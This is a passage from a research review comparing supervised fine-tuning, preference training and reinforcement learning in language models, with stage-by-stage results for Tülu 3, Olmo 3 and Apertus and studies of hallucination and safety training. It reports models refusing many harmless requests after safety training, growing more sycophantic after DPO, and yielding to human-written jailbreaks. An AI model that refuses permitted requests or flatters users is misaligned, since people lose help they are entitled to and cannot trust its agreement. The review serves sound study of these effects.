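None of these methods can add information about what people want, for the same reason that a reward model can't. SPIN and inverse reinforcement learning also assume that the demonstration is better than the model's own answer. Meta found that its SFT model's answers were often as good as the human-written ones, and at that point, this training starts to push the model away from good answers.

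### Separating own outputs from reward

RLHF differs from SFT both in where the answers come from and in whether they are judged, so comparing the two methods can't show which difference matters. Shenfeld and colleagues came closest to separating the effects of these differences, but the outside answers in their experiment may also have differed from the model's own in style, length or difficulty.

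A swap between two models would solve this. Models A and B, similar in ability but from different families, would answer the same requests, and one judge would accept the same share of answers from each. The researchers would then train a copy of each model on its own accepted answers and another copy on the other model's, using ordinary SFT. If $S_{AB}$ is the score of model A after training on B's answers, and so on, the benefit of a model's own outputs is

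$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(S_{AA} + S_{BB} - S_{AB} - S_{BA}\big).$$

Each set of answers appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so if one set is better overall, its advantage largely cancels out. The researchers would repeat the experiment with answers accepted at random to measure what the judgments contribute. The scores should include honesty, appropriate refusals and the retention of earlier abilities, since researchers have so far focused mostly on puzzles.

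If training on a model's own outputs helps, one more pair of copies would show why. These copies would train on accepted answers from the other model to which they already assign about the same probability as their own. If they did as well as the copies trained on their own outputs, the benefit would come from using answers the model already finds probable, and a developer could get it by choosing or rewriting demonstrations to suit the model. If they did worse, the model would have to generate its own training data, and the developer would need a judge or one of the signals derived from demonstrations to use it.

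## How much each training stage adds in openly documented models

Developers usually train an assistant with SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning, but most companies publish scores only for the final model. A few also publish scores after each stage, which gives a rough idea of what each one contributed. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, both from the Allen Institute for AI, and Apertus 1.5, from a group of Swiss research institutions, are among the best-documented recipes.

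### Tülu 3

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 base models on about 940,000 demonstrations, then trained them with DPO on about 350,000 pairs of answers, and finally used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR replaces the reward model with a program that gives a fixed reward if it confirms that the answer is correct, and nothing otherwise. This works for maths problems with known answers and for instructions such as writing exactly three paragraphs. According to Lambert, this last stage used only about 10,000 prompts.

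Each cell gives the score after SFT, then after DPO, then after RLVR.

| Test | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact instructions (IFEval) | 72.8 → 81.1 → 82.4 | 82.1 → 82.6 → 83.2 | 82.4 → 85.0 → 86.0 |
| Open-ended chat (AlpacaEval 2) | 12.4 → 33.5 → 34.5 | 26.3 → 49.6 → 49.8 | 30.4 → 49.8 → 51.4 |
| Maths (MATH) | 31.5 → 42.0 → 43.7 | 53.7 → 62.3 → 63.0 | 63.4 → 59.9 → 67.3 |
| Safety (average of six tests) | 93.1 → 87.2 → 85.5 | 94.4 → 89.0 → 88.3 | 87.7 → 85.5 → 86.7 |

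DPO improved chat by far the most, raising the win rate by 19 to 23 points. The 70B model's average over all 12 tests rose from 72.6 to 76.2 after DPO and stayed there after RLVR. More than half of that rise came from AlpacaEval and more than a quarter from TruthfulQA. The average gain on the other ten tests was under one point.

Safety fell after DPO at all three model sizes. Safety prompts made up about 12% of the SFT data and 15% of the pool of preference prompts, so a shortage of safety examples doesn't explain the drop.

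### Olmo 3

In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) used the same three stages, but with far more reinforcement learning. They trained Think models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, and Instruct models, which answer directly. AIME is a maths competition for American school students.

| Test | Think 7B | Think 32B | Instruct 7B | Instruct 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
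| IFEval | 77.9 → 75.9 → 88.2 | 83.9 → 80.6 → 89.0 | 81.7 → 82.0 → 85.6 | 87.7 → 87.3 → 88.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 43.9 → 50.6 → 52.1 | 69.1 → 78.6 → 74.2 | 21.8 → 43.3 → 40.9 | 42.2 → 69.7 → 59.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 → 62.7 → 64.6 | 66.2 → 70.7 → 72.5 | 7.2 → 20.4 → 32.5 | 8.2 → 23.3 → 57.9 |
| Safety | 65.8 → 67.7 → 70.7 | 64.8 → 65.3 → 68.8 | 89.5 → 89.9 → 87.6 | 92.1 → 88.9 → 89.5 |

DPO again improved chat performance in every model, but reinforcement learning then reversed part of that gain in three of the four. Reinforcement learning helped most with following exact instructions, and it more than doubled the 32B Instruct model's AIME score.

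How much reinforcement learning appears to add depends on how long it runs. Ettinger and colleagues later extended the 32B Think run from 750 steps to 2,300. The score on IFBench, a harder test of following exact instructions that they had not used during development, rose from 47.6 to 68.1, and the safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6. The chat score fell to 69.1, the same as after SFT. They stopped because they ran out of compute, while performance was still improving.

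They also ran a better-controlled comparison on the 7B Think model, applying RLVR with and without DPO first. The scores are averages over ten tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths, coding and following exact instructions.

| | No RLVR | RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 70.1 | 71.9 |
| SFT and DPO | 72.7 | 74.1 |

DPO added 2.6 points without RLVR and 2.2 with it, while RLVR added 1.8 points without DPO and 1.4 with it. The model therefore seems to learn mostly different things from the two stages. However, these results come from a single run, and the ten tests did not cover chat or safety.

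Another of their experiments supports the view that models can learn things from comparisons that they can't learn from demonstrations. A 7B model averaged 70.3 on the same ten tests after SFT. Further SFT on answers from Qwen3-32B, which averaged 83.2, lowered its score to 64.5. DPO instead raised the score to 72.9, using the same answers as the preferred ones and answers from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B as the rejected ones. They concluded that the model had little left to learn from imitation but could still learn from the contrast between good and bad answers. Pan and colleagues had found that SFT on the best answers gave nearly all the benefit of DPO in general conversation, but their model, unlike this one, had not already been through SFT on a huge set of worked solutions.

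Ettinger and colleagues assumed that the larger model's answer in each of these pairs would be better, without having the pairs judged individually. This may have had a harmful side effect that their tables don't cover. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B became more than twice as likely to agree with users sycophantically after DPO, and that RLVR did not undo the change. Training only on pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged led to less sycophancy than training only on pairs chosen by model size.

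### Apertus 1.5

In Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, DPO always came before reinforcement learning, so its large effect on chat might have come only from going first. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) reversed the order in *Apertus 1.5*. They also gave their 8B model a short final training stage to bring it closer to the Apertus charter, a published set of principles for the model's behaviour. In that stage, the model writes an answer, and a judge model compares it with the charter and suggests improvements. Self-distillation then trains the model, without the suggestions in its prompt, to predict its own answer as it would with them.

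Each row below gives a model's scores after one more stage of training. ToxiGen tests how models handle toxic language, and BBQ tests for social bias.

| Model and latest stage | IFEval | AlpacaEval | MATH | ToxiGen | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, SFT | 80.2 | 20.0 | 35.2 | 53.8 | 62.9 |
| 8B, reinforcement learning | 85.8 | 20.6 | 39.7 | 73.3 | 67.4 |
| 8B, DPO | 89.6 | 32.7 | 44.6 | 81.9 | 67.8 |
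| 8B, charter stage | 90.0 | 42.7 | 41.4 | 81.7 | 67.6 |
| 70B, SFT | 83.5 | 22.6 | 38.0 | 77.7 | 65.7 |
| 70B, reinforcement learning | 90.8 | 25.9 | 45.8 | 83.8 | 68.1 |
| 70B, DPO | 89.8 | 59.4 | 52.8 | 86.8 | 80.5 |

Reinforcement learning barely changed the chat scores, while DPO raised them by 12 and 34 points. The link between preference training and chat scores therefore holds in all nine models, whichever stage comes first. It is less clear how much users would notice, because language models judge AlpacaEval and also chose or wrote most of the preferred answers, so part of the gain may come from preferences these models share.

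Xu and colleagues also tried different stages directly after SFT on the 8B model, which had scored 80.2 on IFEval. DPO on a fixed set of other models' answers barely changed the score (80.0), while online DPO, which used a judge's rankings of the model's own fresh answers, raised it to 86.1. That is about the same as the 85.8 from reinforcement learning, even though the judge scored only general helpfulness and no program checked whether the answers followed the instructions. This is good evidence that a model benefits from learning from its own outputs, although the two versions of DPO also used different judges. Online DPO added only 3.8 points after reinforcement learning, compared with 5.9 directly after SFT, so the measured gain from a stage depends partly on which stages came before it.

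### Whether safety rises or falls after SFT

After SFT, safety scores fell in some of these models and rose in others, depending largely on how high they already were. The three Tülu models and the two Olmo Instruct models scored between 88 and 94 after SFT and finished 1 to 8 points lower. The two Olmo Think models scored about 65 after SFT and finished higher.

Apertus also improved, but its developers had deliberately left most of the safety training until after SFT. Only about 16,000 of its 3.7 million SFT examples (0.4%) dealt with refusals. Its low safety score after SFT therefore reflects that plan and is weak evidence of what SFT could have achieved.

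Preference training raised Apertus's average safety score by 4 to 5 points, but it also made the models refuse far too often. Xu and colleagues tested them on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The 8B model refused 3.6% of these after SFT and 81.5% at the end of training, while the 70B model's refusal rate rose from 2.9% to 67.6%. The researchers note that refusing some of these requests is reasonable. Still, 31.5% of human-written jailbreaks worked on the final 8B model, so many of its new refusals seem to have been triggered by alarming words rather than actual danger.

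### What the tables leave out

All these tables start after SFT, so they don't show how much SFT added. A preliminary experiment by Ettinger and colleagues suggests that it can add a lot. They fine-tuned an earlier Olmo model on 100,000 examples of mathematical, scientific and coding problems, and it scored 35.7 on IFEval. Adding up to 100,000 demonstrations of precise instruction following raised that score to 70.4. Adding ordinary conversations instead raised the chat score from 19.0 to 38.5. The choice of demonstrations thus affected instruction following more than any later stage in the tables did.

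The stages also used different kinds and amounts of data, and the developers tuned each stage to prepare for the next, so a recipe that ended with SFT would probably have had a different SFT stage. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a partial test of whether more SFT could replace reinforcement learning. Nvidia compared a model trained with about three passes through the SFT data and then RLVR with a model trained with SFT alone for about five passes, until it stopped improving. The RLVR model did as well or better in every area tested. This shows that repeating the same demonstrations wasn't enough to replace RLVR, but Nvidia did not test better or more varied ones.

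Scores can also overstate the gains from a training stage if developers used the same tests to tune it. DPO raised the 70B Apertus model's average by 5.9 points on the tests used during development, but by only 0.7 points on six tests that Xu and colleagues had set aside. The two sets aren't equivalent, since the six don't include a chat test, where DPO helps most.

A better experiment would vary the order of the stages and hold the data constant. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) comes closer to this, with sequences such as SFT-DPO-GRPO and SFT-GRPO-DPO. All stages before the last use data balanced between two groups, such as two political parties, so that the model reaches the last stage with little preference for either. Any strong preference it shows afterwards should come from that stage. The same design could work for honesty or refusals, where the effect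 of each stage is least clear from published recipes.

### Demonstrations written by reward-trained models

The SFT scores in these tables also don't measure training without rewards, because other models wrote many of the demonstrations. For Tülu 3, GPT-4o wrote the new maths solutions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote new Python programs, though the data also included older collections with answers written by people. The answers for Olmo 3 Think came largely from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Olmo 3 Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model, and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that its added training data included answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Xu and colleagues used demonstrations from several large open models, including Qwen3-235B and Kimi-K2.5.

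Most of these teacher models had themselves been trained with rewards. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes two kinds of reward used to train DeepSeek R1. Training first used fixed rules that rewarded correct answers, the right format and consistent use of one language. A later stage added a neural reward model for preferences.

A student can inherit the effect of such rewards without ever seeing a score. SFT on the answers of a teacher $\pi_T$ minimises, up to a constant, the KL divergence

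$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

which is zero when the student's distribution equals the teacher's. The ideal student therefore gives high-scoring answers exactly as often as the teacher does. In the earlier worked example, SFT on answers from the model reweighted with $\beta = 1$ would match that model's mean quality of about 8.2, against 6.0 for SFT on the original demonstrations. If the teacher's judge had overrated long and confident answers, the student would learn to write those too.

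Filtering adds further judgments. Ettinger and colleagues kept only the programs that passed tests written by GPT-4.1, and Xu and colleagues used one model to judge safety answers written by another. If the filter accepts an answer with probability $a(x,y)$, the student learns to imitate $\pi_T(y\mid x)\,a(x,y)$, rescaled to sum to one.

### Copying style and copying ability

Early attempts to copy a stronger model were disappointing. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) studied open models fine-tuned on the answers of proprietary ones such as ChatGPT. The fine-tuned models picked up the style and persona and became better at following instructions, but fell short on facts, coding and problem solving. Crowd workers had trouble seeing the difference, which is a reason to distrust win rates from human raters in that period.

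The researchers concluded that a company with a much better base model is fairly safe from imitators. They also concluded that if two companies have equally good base models, either can cheaply copy the other's persona and behaviour without paying for its own annotations. The second conclusion matters more for alignment, because manner and willingness to follow instructions are much of what RLHF was meant to provide.

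*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reported a very different result for reasoning. DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on R1's outputs and compared it with a model of the same size it had trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model did significantly better on every benchmark. DeepSeek trained its fine-tuned Qwen models, of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026).

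Two differences may explain why ability transferred this time. R1 writes out its reasoning, so the models fine-tuned on its outputs were trained on the steps to an answer as well as the answer. Qwen2.5 was also a much stronger base model than those available in 2023, and may already have had most of the knowledge the reasoning required. Neither study isolates these factors.

The R1 students' abilities were also uneven. In Ettinger and colleagues' tests, the 32B student scored 70.3 on AIME 2024, close to the 73.5 that Olmo 3 Think scored after SFT. But its chat win rate was only 26.2, against 69.1 for the Olmo model. The two models' safety scores were similar, at 63.6 and 64.8. This student was strong at maths but weak at conversation, whereas Gudibande and colleagues' imitation models had copied their teacher's manner but not its ability. What a student learns seems to depend on what the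 demonstrations contain, and training on a good teacher's outputs doesn't guarantee a good assistant.

DeepSeek's comparison shows that a small model can do without its own reinforcement learning if it is distilled from a stronger model that has already had it. DeepSeek called distillation economical and effective, but expected that going beyond existing abilities would still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

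### When the teacher grades the student's answers

SFT on a teacher's answers still doesn't show the student how to recover from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this, because the teacher grades answers the student has written. In its basic form, the signal for each token is

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

If the student gives a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the signal is $-2.3$, and training makes the token less likely. If the two probabilities are equal, the signal is zero.

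Nvidia adopted this method in 2026. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes how the company trained several specialist teachers and distilled them into one student, instead of relying only on successive stages of reinforcement learning. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) explains that the method is practical because the teacher can grade every token by reading the student's answer once, and no program is needed to check the result. In the second of two rounds, an alignment specialist supplied 30% of the training, three vision and video specialists supplied 60%, and an earlier version of the student supplied the remaining 10%, to limit how far the student changed. Some test scores peaked within a few steps and then declined, so a model can be overtrained even with feedback on every token.

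The method is close to DAgger, with the teacher as the expert. It also makes the student's inheritance from the teacher more direct. If the teacher's probabilities reflect a reward, that reward now affects the training signal for every token the student writes.

### A test without second-hand rewards

A clean test of SFT would start with a base model that had never been trained on the output of a reward-trained assistant, but such models are now hard to find. Apertus sometimes misidentifies itself as another company's model, and Xu and colleagues think the likely cause is model-written text in the pretraining data. Olmo 3's developers deliberately added instructions and reasoning traces to the later part of pretraining. Building a clean base model would require text from before about 2022, or a very reliable filter for model-written text.

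People would then have to write the demonstrations without help from an assistant, and nobody could use a reward model to select the answers or choose which version of the trained model to keep. One copy of the base model would train on these demonstrations and then go through RLHF. Another would train on the same demonstrations plus further ones that took as much human work as the RLHF did. People would have to judge the results, because a language model used as a judge has usually learned from rewards too.

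Nobody appears to have run this test in full. InstructGPT and LIMA came closest, with demonstrations written mostly by people. But a reward model helped choose InstructGPT's SFT model, and LIMA had no RLHF version for comparison. Olmo 3 also has versions that go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, but that base model had already been trained on reasoning traces.

A cheaper experiment could at least measure how much reward passes from teacher to student. The developers of Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and Apertus have released their models from each stage, so researchers could have one of these models answer the same requests as it was after SFT and as it was at the end of training. They would then fine-tune two copies of a base model, one on each set of answers. If $S_{\text{SFT}}$ and $S_{\text{final}}$ are the copies' scores, the difference

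$$S_{\text{final}} - S_{\text{SFT}}$$

shows how much of the later stages' effect a student can pick up from demonstrations alone. Scoring the two copies on sycophancy and needless refusals as well would show whether the faults carry over as easily as the abilities.

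## Whether demonstrations teach models to make things up

A model fine-tuned on a stronger model's answers learns to repeat facts that may not have been in its pretraining data. In a 2023 talk, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman predicted that such models would make things up more often, and argued that demonstrations written by people have the same effect. He saw reinforcement learning as an important part of the solution, while the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg called it necessary.

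### Facts the model has and facts it lacks

Schulman's examples, as The Decoder reported them, are two demonstrations about Star Wars. In the first, the question is what genre the film is, and the answer is "Sci-Fi". This fact appears many times in a base model's pretraining data, so fine-tuning only teaches the model to give an answer it has already learned. In the second, the question is what the spin-off about Han Solo is called, and the answer is "Solo". If the pretraining data contained nothing about that film, the model has no basis for the answer, and fine-tuning trains it to name a title anyway. Both answers are correct, and the person who writes the demonstrations can't tell which of the questions the model could already have answered.

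Demonstrations can also teach a model to withhold correct answers, if the demonstrator writes "I don't know" in response to questions the model could answer. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, expected both fabrication and withholding in open models trained on GPT's answers, because those models have learned different facts from OpenAI's.

Goldberg limits the argument to questions that a model has to answer from its own knowledge. He considers supervised training very effective for tasks based on a supplied text, such as summarising. He also thinks it does no harm if a model merely memorises the title "Solo". The problem arises when the model generalises, because it then learns to produce a plausible title whenever someone asks for one. Developers want models to generalise, so on this account successful training makes the problem worse.

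A reward applies to answers the model has given itself, so it can penalise false confidence. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $c$ points. A model with a chance $p$ of being right can expect

$$p - c\,(1-p)$$

points from answering, which is more than zero only if

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With $c=0$ it should always guess, with $c=1$ it should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with $c=3$ when it is more than 75% likely. Schulman thought demonstrations can teach a model how to express doubt, and reinforcement learning can teach it when to do so. He conceded that ordinary RLHF does this poorly. Its reward model predicts which of two answers people will prefer, but not how much worse a false one is, and raters often lack the information to check the answers.

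### How learning new facts affects old ones

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the argument on PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google. To find out what the model knew, they first asked it each question, such as "Where is Paris located?", using ten prompts with different examples. For each prompt, they collected the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples. They then compared all 170 answers to the question with the correct one.

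| Category | The model's answers before training | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most likely answer always right | 24% |
| Maybe known | Most likely answer sometimes right | 23% |
| Weakly known | Only random samples ever right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | 36% |

They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When its test performance peaked, after five to ten passes through the data, it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. Up to that point the unknown facts did almost no harm, since removing them barely changed the results.

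The harm came with longer training. For every 10% of the training set that consisted of unknown facts the model had learned, accuracy on the test questions fell by about 0.8 percentage points. The same amount of learned known facts raised it by about 0.7 points. When the model trained only on unknown facts, its accuracy on the highly known test questions was 95.6% at the peak and 55.8% after 50 passes. When it trained only on highly known facts, that accuracy stayed above 98%.

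Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that the training data didn't contain. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at saying who founded an organisation. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model had probably learned a habit of giving answers it had no basis for, as Schulman's argument predicts. But their results also suggest two easy precautions that don't require a reward, stopping training early or leaving out the unknown facts.

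### Bluffing or overwriting

Later experiments cast doubt on the idea that the model learns to bluff. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. They trained the models on equal numbers of known and unknown facts and measured accuracy on other facts the models had known well. In the smallest Qwen model, accuracy peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Accuracy stayed stable when training used only known facts.

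The researchers then taught the model which countries a set of invented places were in. Some places had names built from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes for names. If training on unsupported answers creates a general habit of making things up, both kinds of name should lower accuracy on real places by similar amounts. With a million invented places, the realistic names lowered it by 39 points and the codes by no more than 4. Names that mixed real parts with code fell in between, and they lowered accuracy more when the model's internal representations of them were closer to those of real cities.

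Kaplan and colleagues explain this as interference. A model stores facts about similar names in overlapping ways, so teaching it that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece. If they are right, memorising itself causes the errors, and Goldberg was wrong to think it harmless. A defender of the original argument could reply that the model had learned to guess only about things that look like places, and that random codes don't. The experiment also counts only errors on questions the model used to answer correctly, so it doesn't measure whether the model makes up answers about things it never knew, which was Schulman's main worry.

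Supervised fine-tuning can be modified to reduce the forgetting, at least. Kaplan and colleagues trained the model on known facts for one pass, kept a frozen copy, and continued training on all the facts with a KL penalty for moving away from the copy's predictions. This reduced the drop in accuracy from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned the new facts almost as well. On 15,000 examples from Alpaca, the method reduced the drop from 7.4 points to 1.7 and slightly improved the chat score.

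### Longer answers and preference data

Preference training can have the same fault as SFT. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B to write short biographies and checked each claim automatically. Some of the training biographies came from the base model alone. Others came from the same model with access to retrieved documents, which made it much more accurate (55.4% of its claims were correct).

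| Training | Correct claims | False claims per biography |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1% | 22.0 |
| SFT on the model's own biographies | 37.9% | 21.8 |
| SFT on biographies written with documents | 35.7% | 23.7 |
| DPO, the model's more accurate biographies over its less accurate ones | 41.6% | 20.7 |
| DPO, biographies written with documents over its own | 23.5% | 34.9 |

Training on the more accurate biographies made the model less accurate, and DPO reduced accuracy far more than SFT did. Training the model to prefer better-informed answers seems to have taught it to write as if it were better informed. Comparisons alone don't solve the problem, since DPO helped only when both answers came from the model itself and a check against the facts had picked the better one.

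### What InstructGPT invented

One of the first readers to object to Goldberg's post pointed out that InstructGPT's SFT model made things up less often than its RLHF model. OpenAI's announcement reports the figures, averaged over model sizes.

| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT (RLHF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with invented facts (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA (higher is better) | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

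Ouyang and colleagues report that GPT-3 invented facts at a rate of 41% and InstructGPT at 21%, slightly higher than the 17.2% in the announcement. With either figure, RLHF roughly halved GPT-3's rate but left it more than twice as high as SFT's. Another reader of Goldberg's post cited graphs in the paper's appendix and replied that SFT was ahead only in the largest model, and by a small margin. That is hard to reconcile with such a large gap in the average.

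The result is a good reason to doubt that RLHF generally makes models invent less, but it doesn't refute Goldberg. The invented facts were in tasks such as summarisation, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, and Goldberg excludes those tasks from his argument. The SFT model may also have invented less because it wrote shorter answers. TruthfulQA tests the model's own knowledge, which is closer to what Goldberg had in mind. On that test, SFT scored slightly lower than the base model, while RLHF nearly doubled the score.

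Models trained with RLHF still made many things up. When the researchers asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the largest InstructGPT model cited experts who don't exist, replying that "some experts believe" a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. It added that no hard scientific evidence supported this, which made the answer sound humble.

### Demonstrating "I don't know"

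The supervised remedy gives a model information about the gaps in its own knowledge, which the HHH prompt could not do. *R-Tuning* (2023) first tests the model on a set of questions to find which ones it gets wrong. The demonstrations for those questions are then written to express uncertainty, while the rest keep the right answer. Models trained this way were considerably more accurate on the questions they answered than models that answered everything.

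Gekhman and colleagues tried this on a training set in which half the facts were unknown, replacing the answers to those with "I don't know". As shares of all test questions, their results work out as follows:

| Demonstrations for unknown facts | Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | Best point | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| True answer | 50 passes | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
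| "I don't know" | Best point | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

At the best point, the new demonstrations reduced wrong answers by about 35 percentage points and right answers by about 7. Longer training hardly changed the error rate, so SFT can evidently teach a model something about when to express doubt as well as how.

This requires checking the model's answers against the truth, because neither a demonstrator nor the model's confident tone reveals which answers are wrong. But the check only determines which demonstration to write. Training then raises the probability of that demonstration as usual, without scoring new answers or using a reward model. Goldberg counts any method that uses an external scoring function as reinforcement learning, so he could include this one. His argument would then show only that somebody has to grade the model's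 answers, not that the model has to be trained on a reward.

*KARL* (2026) argues that this remedy leads models to memorise patterns of refusal, turn down questions they could answer and generalise poorly to new subjects. Developers also have to repeat the labelling for every model, because each has learned different facts. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) warns that such training can leave a model too cautious or still inventing answers.

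*TIAR* (2026) shows that learned caution can be uneven. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained with R-Tuning, declined 95.7% of questions whose answers nobody knows in one test, but only 45.6% of questions with a false premise in another. A model can learn to decline questions with unknown answers without learning to recognize false premises.

### Rewards and benchmarks that favour guessing

Reinforcement learning has no advantage here if its reward treats "I don't know" as a wrong answer. The verifiable rewards used for Tülu 3 do this (the case $c=0$ above), so guessing can only increase the model's reward. Reward models trained on preferences can have a similar effect, since they often favour longer and more detailed answers. Lin, Gao and colleagues found that this led to more false claims.

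Benchmarks that report plain accuracy have the same bias. On such a benchmark, Gekhman and colleagues' cautious model would score 36.3%, below the 43.0% of the model that always answers, although it makes less than half as many errors. If the benchmark gave one point for each right answer and deducted more than about a fifth of a point for each wrong one, the cautious model would score higher. A developer who picks models by accuracy alone would therefore discard the benefit of training a model to be cautious, whether that training used demonstrations or rewards.

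*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) added a reward for answering "I don't know" to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Moderate rewards for this answer significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Supervised training on "I don't know" answers before reinforcement learning could make models abstain more often where they should. This fits Goldberg's earlier point that a reward can't encourage an answer the model never gives. He also expected that both methods might teach a model to say "I don't know" too often.

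### Comparing the two at equal cost

A direct test would give supervised learning and reinforcement learning the same information about the model's errors. Two copies of a model would first get a little SFT on "I don't know", so that each sometimes gives that answer. The supervised copy would then train on the right answer for questions where at least 75% of its sampled answers were correct, and on "I don't know" for the rest. The other copy would train by reinforcement learning with $c=3$, which sets the same threshold.

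The supervised and reinforcement learning runs would have to use the same amount of computation and the same number of graded answers. Gekhman and colleagues' method needs 170 graded answers per question, or 1.7 million for 10,000 questions, and the reinforcement learning run could use the same number. A further supervised copy should have its knowledge measured again halfway through training, within the same limits, because training may change what it can answer.

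*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) offers a suitable way to score the results. It divides the test questions by whether the original model answered them correctly, then measures how much accuracy the trained model keeps on the questions the original got right and how often it abstains on the others. The test should also cover new subjects, false premises and answers several paragraphs long, where true and false claims mix. If the supervised copies did as well as the reinforcement-learned ones throughout, developers could teach this part of honesty without a reward. If they fell behind only on new kinds of question, reinforcement learning would have taught the model a more general ability to tell which questions it can answer correctly, as Schulman expected.

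## Whether supervised safety training holds up in unfamiliar situations

A model can avoid false claims and harm by answering nothing, but a useful assistant has to refuse plainly harmful requests, answer harmless requests that only sound harmful, and behave well in situations unlike its training data. A model can do any one of these and fail at the others. A few hundred demonstrations can teach it to refuse, but it is harder to teach it when to help, and even harder to predict how it will behave in unfamiliar situations.

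### A few hundred refusals

Models trained only to follow instructions tend to follow harmful ones too. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 20,000 general examples from Alpaca, then gave it malicious instructions. Of the first 50 answers they read, 44 were unsafe.

The researchers then retrained the model with 100 to 2,000 safety demonstrations added to its training data. The requests came from a public collection of attempts to get harmful answers out of a model. GPT-3.5 rephrased them as instructions and wrote the answers, mostly refusals, which the researchers reviewed by hand. Harm scores began to fall with only 100 demonstrations and were much lower with 500 to 1,000, about 2 to 5% of the training data. By comparison, LIMA's 13 refusals were 1.3% of its data. The model did about as well as before on general questions, and LLaMA 13B and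 Falcon 7B gave similar results.

With 2,000 safety demonstrations in its training data, however, the model gave needlessly cautious answers to more than half of 50 harmless requests, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" The requests were written to resemble harmful ones, so the rate in ordinary use would be much lower.

The refusals also depended on how a request was worded. Models trained to refuse questions such as "How do I break into a house?" complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained to refuse instructions. Even the model trained without safety data usually gave a safe answer when asked whether it agreed with a hateful claim, but it would argue for the claim when instructed to. Models evidently learn something narrower from such demonstrations than a general rule against helping people do harm.

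### Where to draw the line

If every training request that contains the word "kill" ends in a refusal, a model that refuses whenever it sees the word fits the data as well as one that recognises danger, but it will also refuse to explain how to kill weeds. Preference data could correct this by ranking a helpful answer about weeds above a refusal. A reward can also reflect how bad each mistake is, which sets a threshold for refusing, just as the penalty for wrong answers sets one for saying "I don't know". If helping with a harmful request is nine times as bad as a needless refusal, the model should refuse whenever the chance of harm is above 10%. Demonstrations contain this threshold only if the people writing them apply it consistently, including to requests close to the threshold.

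Another argument for comparisons is that a rejected answer shows the model what to avoid. Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*, tested something close to this. They gave base models ordinary demonstrations together with harmful answers to avoid, and no refusals at all. The simpler of their two methods adds a penalty for each harmful answer $y$ to a request $x$:

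$$-\log\big(1-\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big).$$

The other method also penalises words with similar meanings, and it made LLaMA 7B nearly safe on the researchers' tests using only 100 harmful answers. But as the models became safer, they refused more harmless requests. When the researchers plotted safety against needless refusals at different points in training, both methods fell on the same curve as Bianchi and colleagues' recipe. Copying refusals therefore can't be the only cause of excessive refusal, and examples of what to avoid did not help these models tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

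As a remedy, Lu and colleagues also tried adding harmless requests that contain alarming words to the training data, with helpful answers written by another model. LLaMA 7B then became less safe. When they increased the penalty on harmful answers to compensate, the model sometimes replied in languages other than English.

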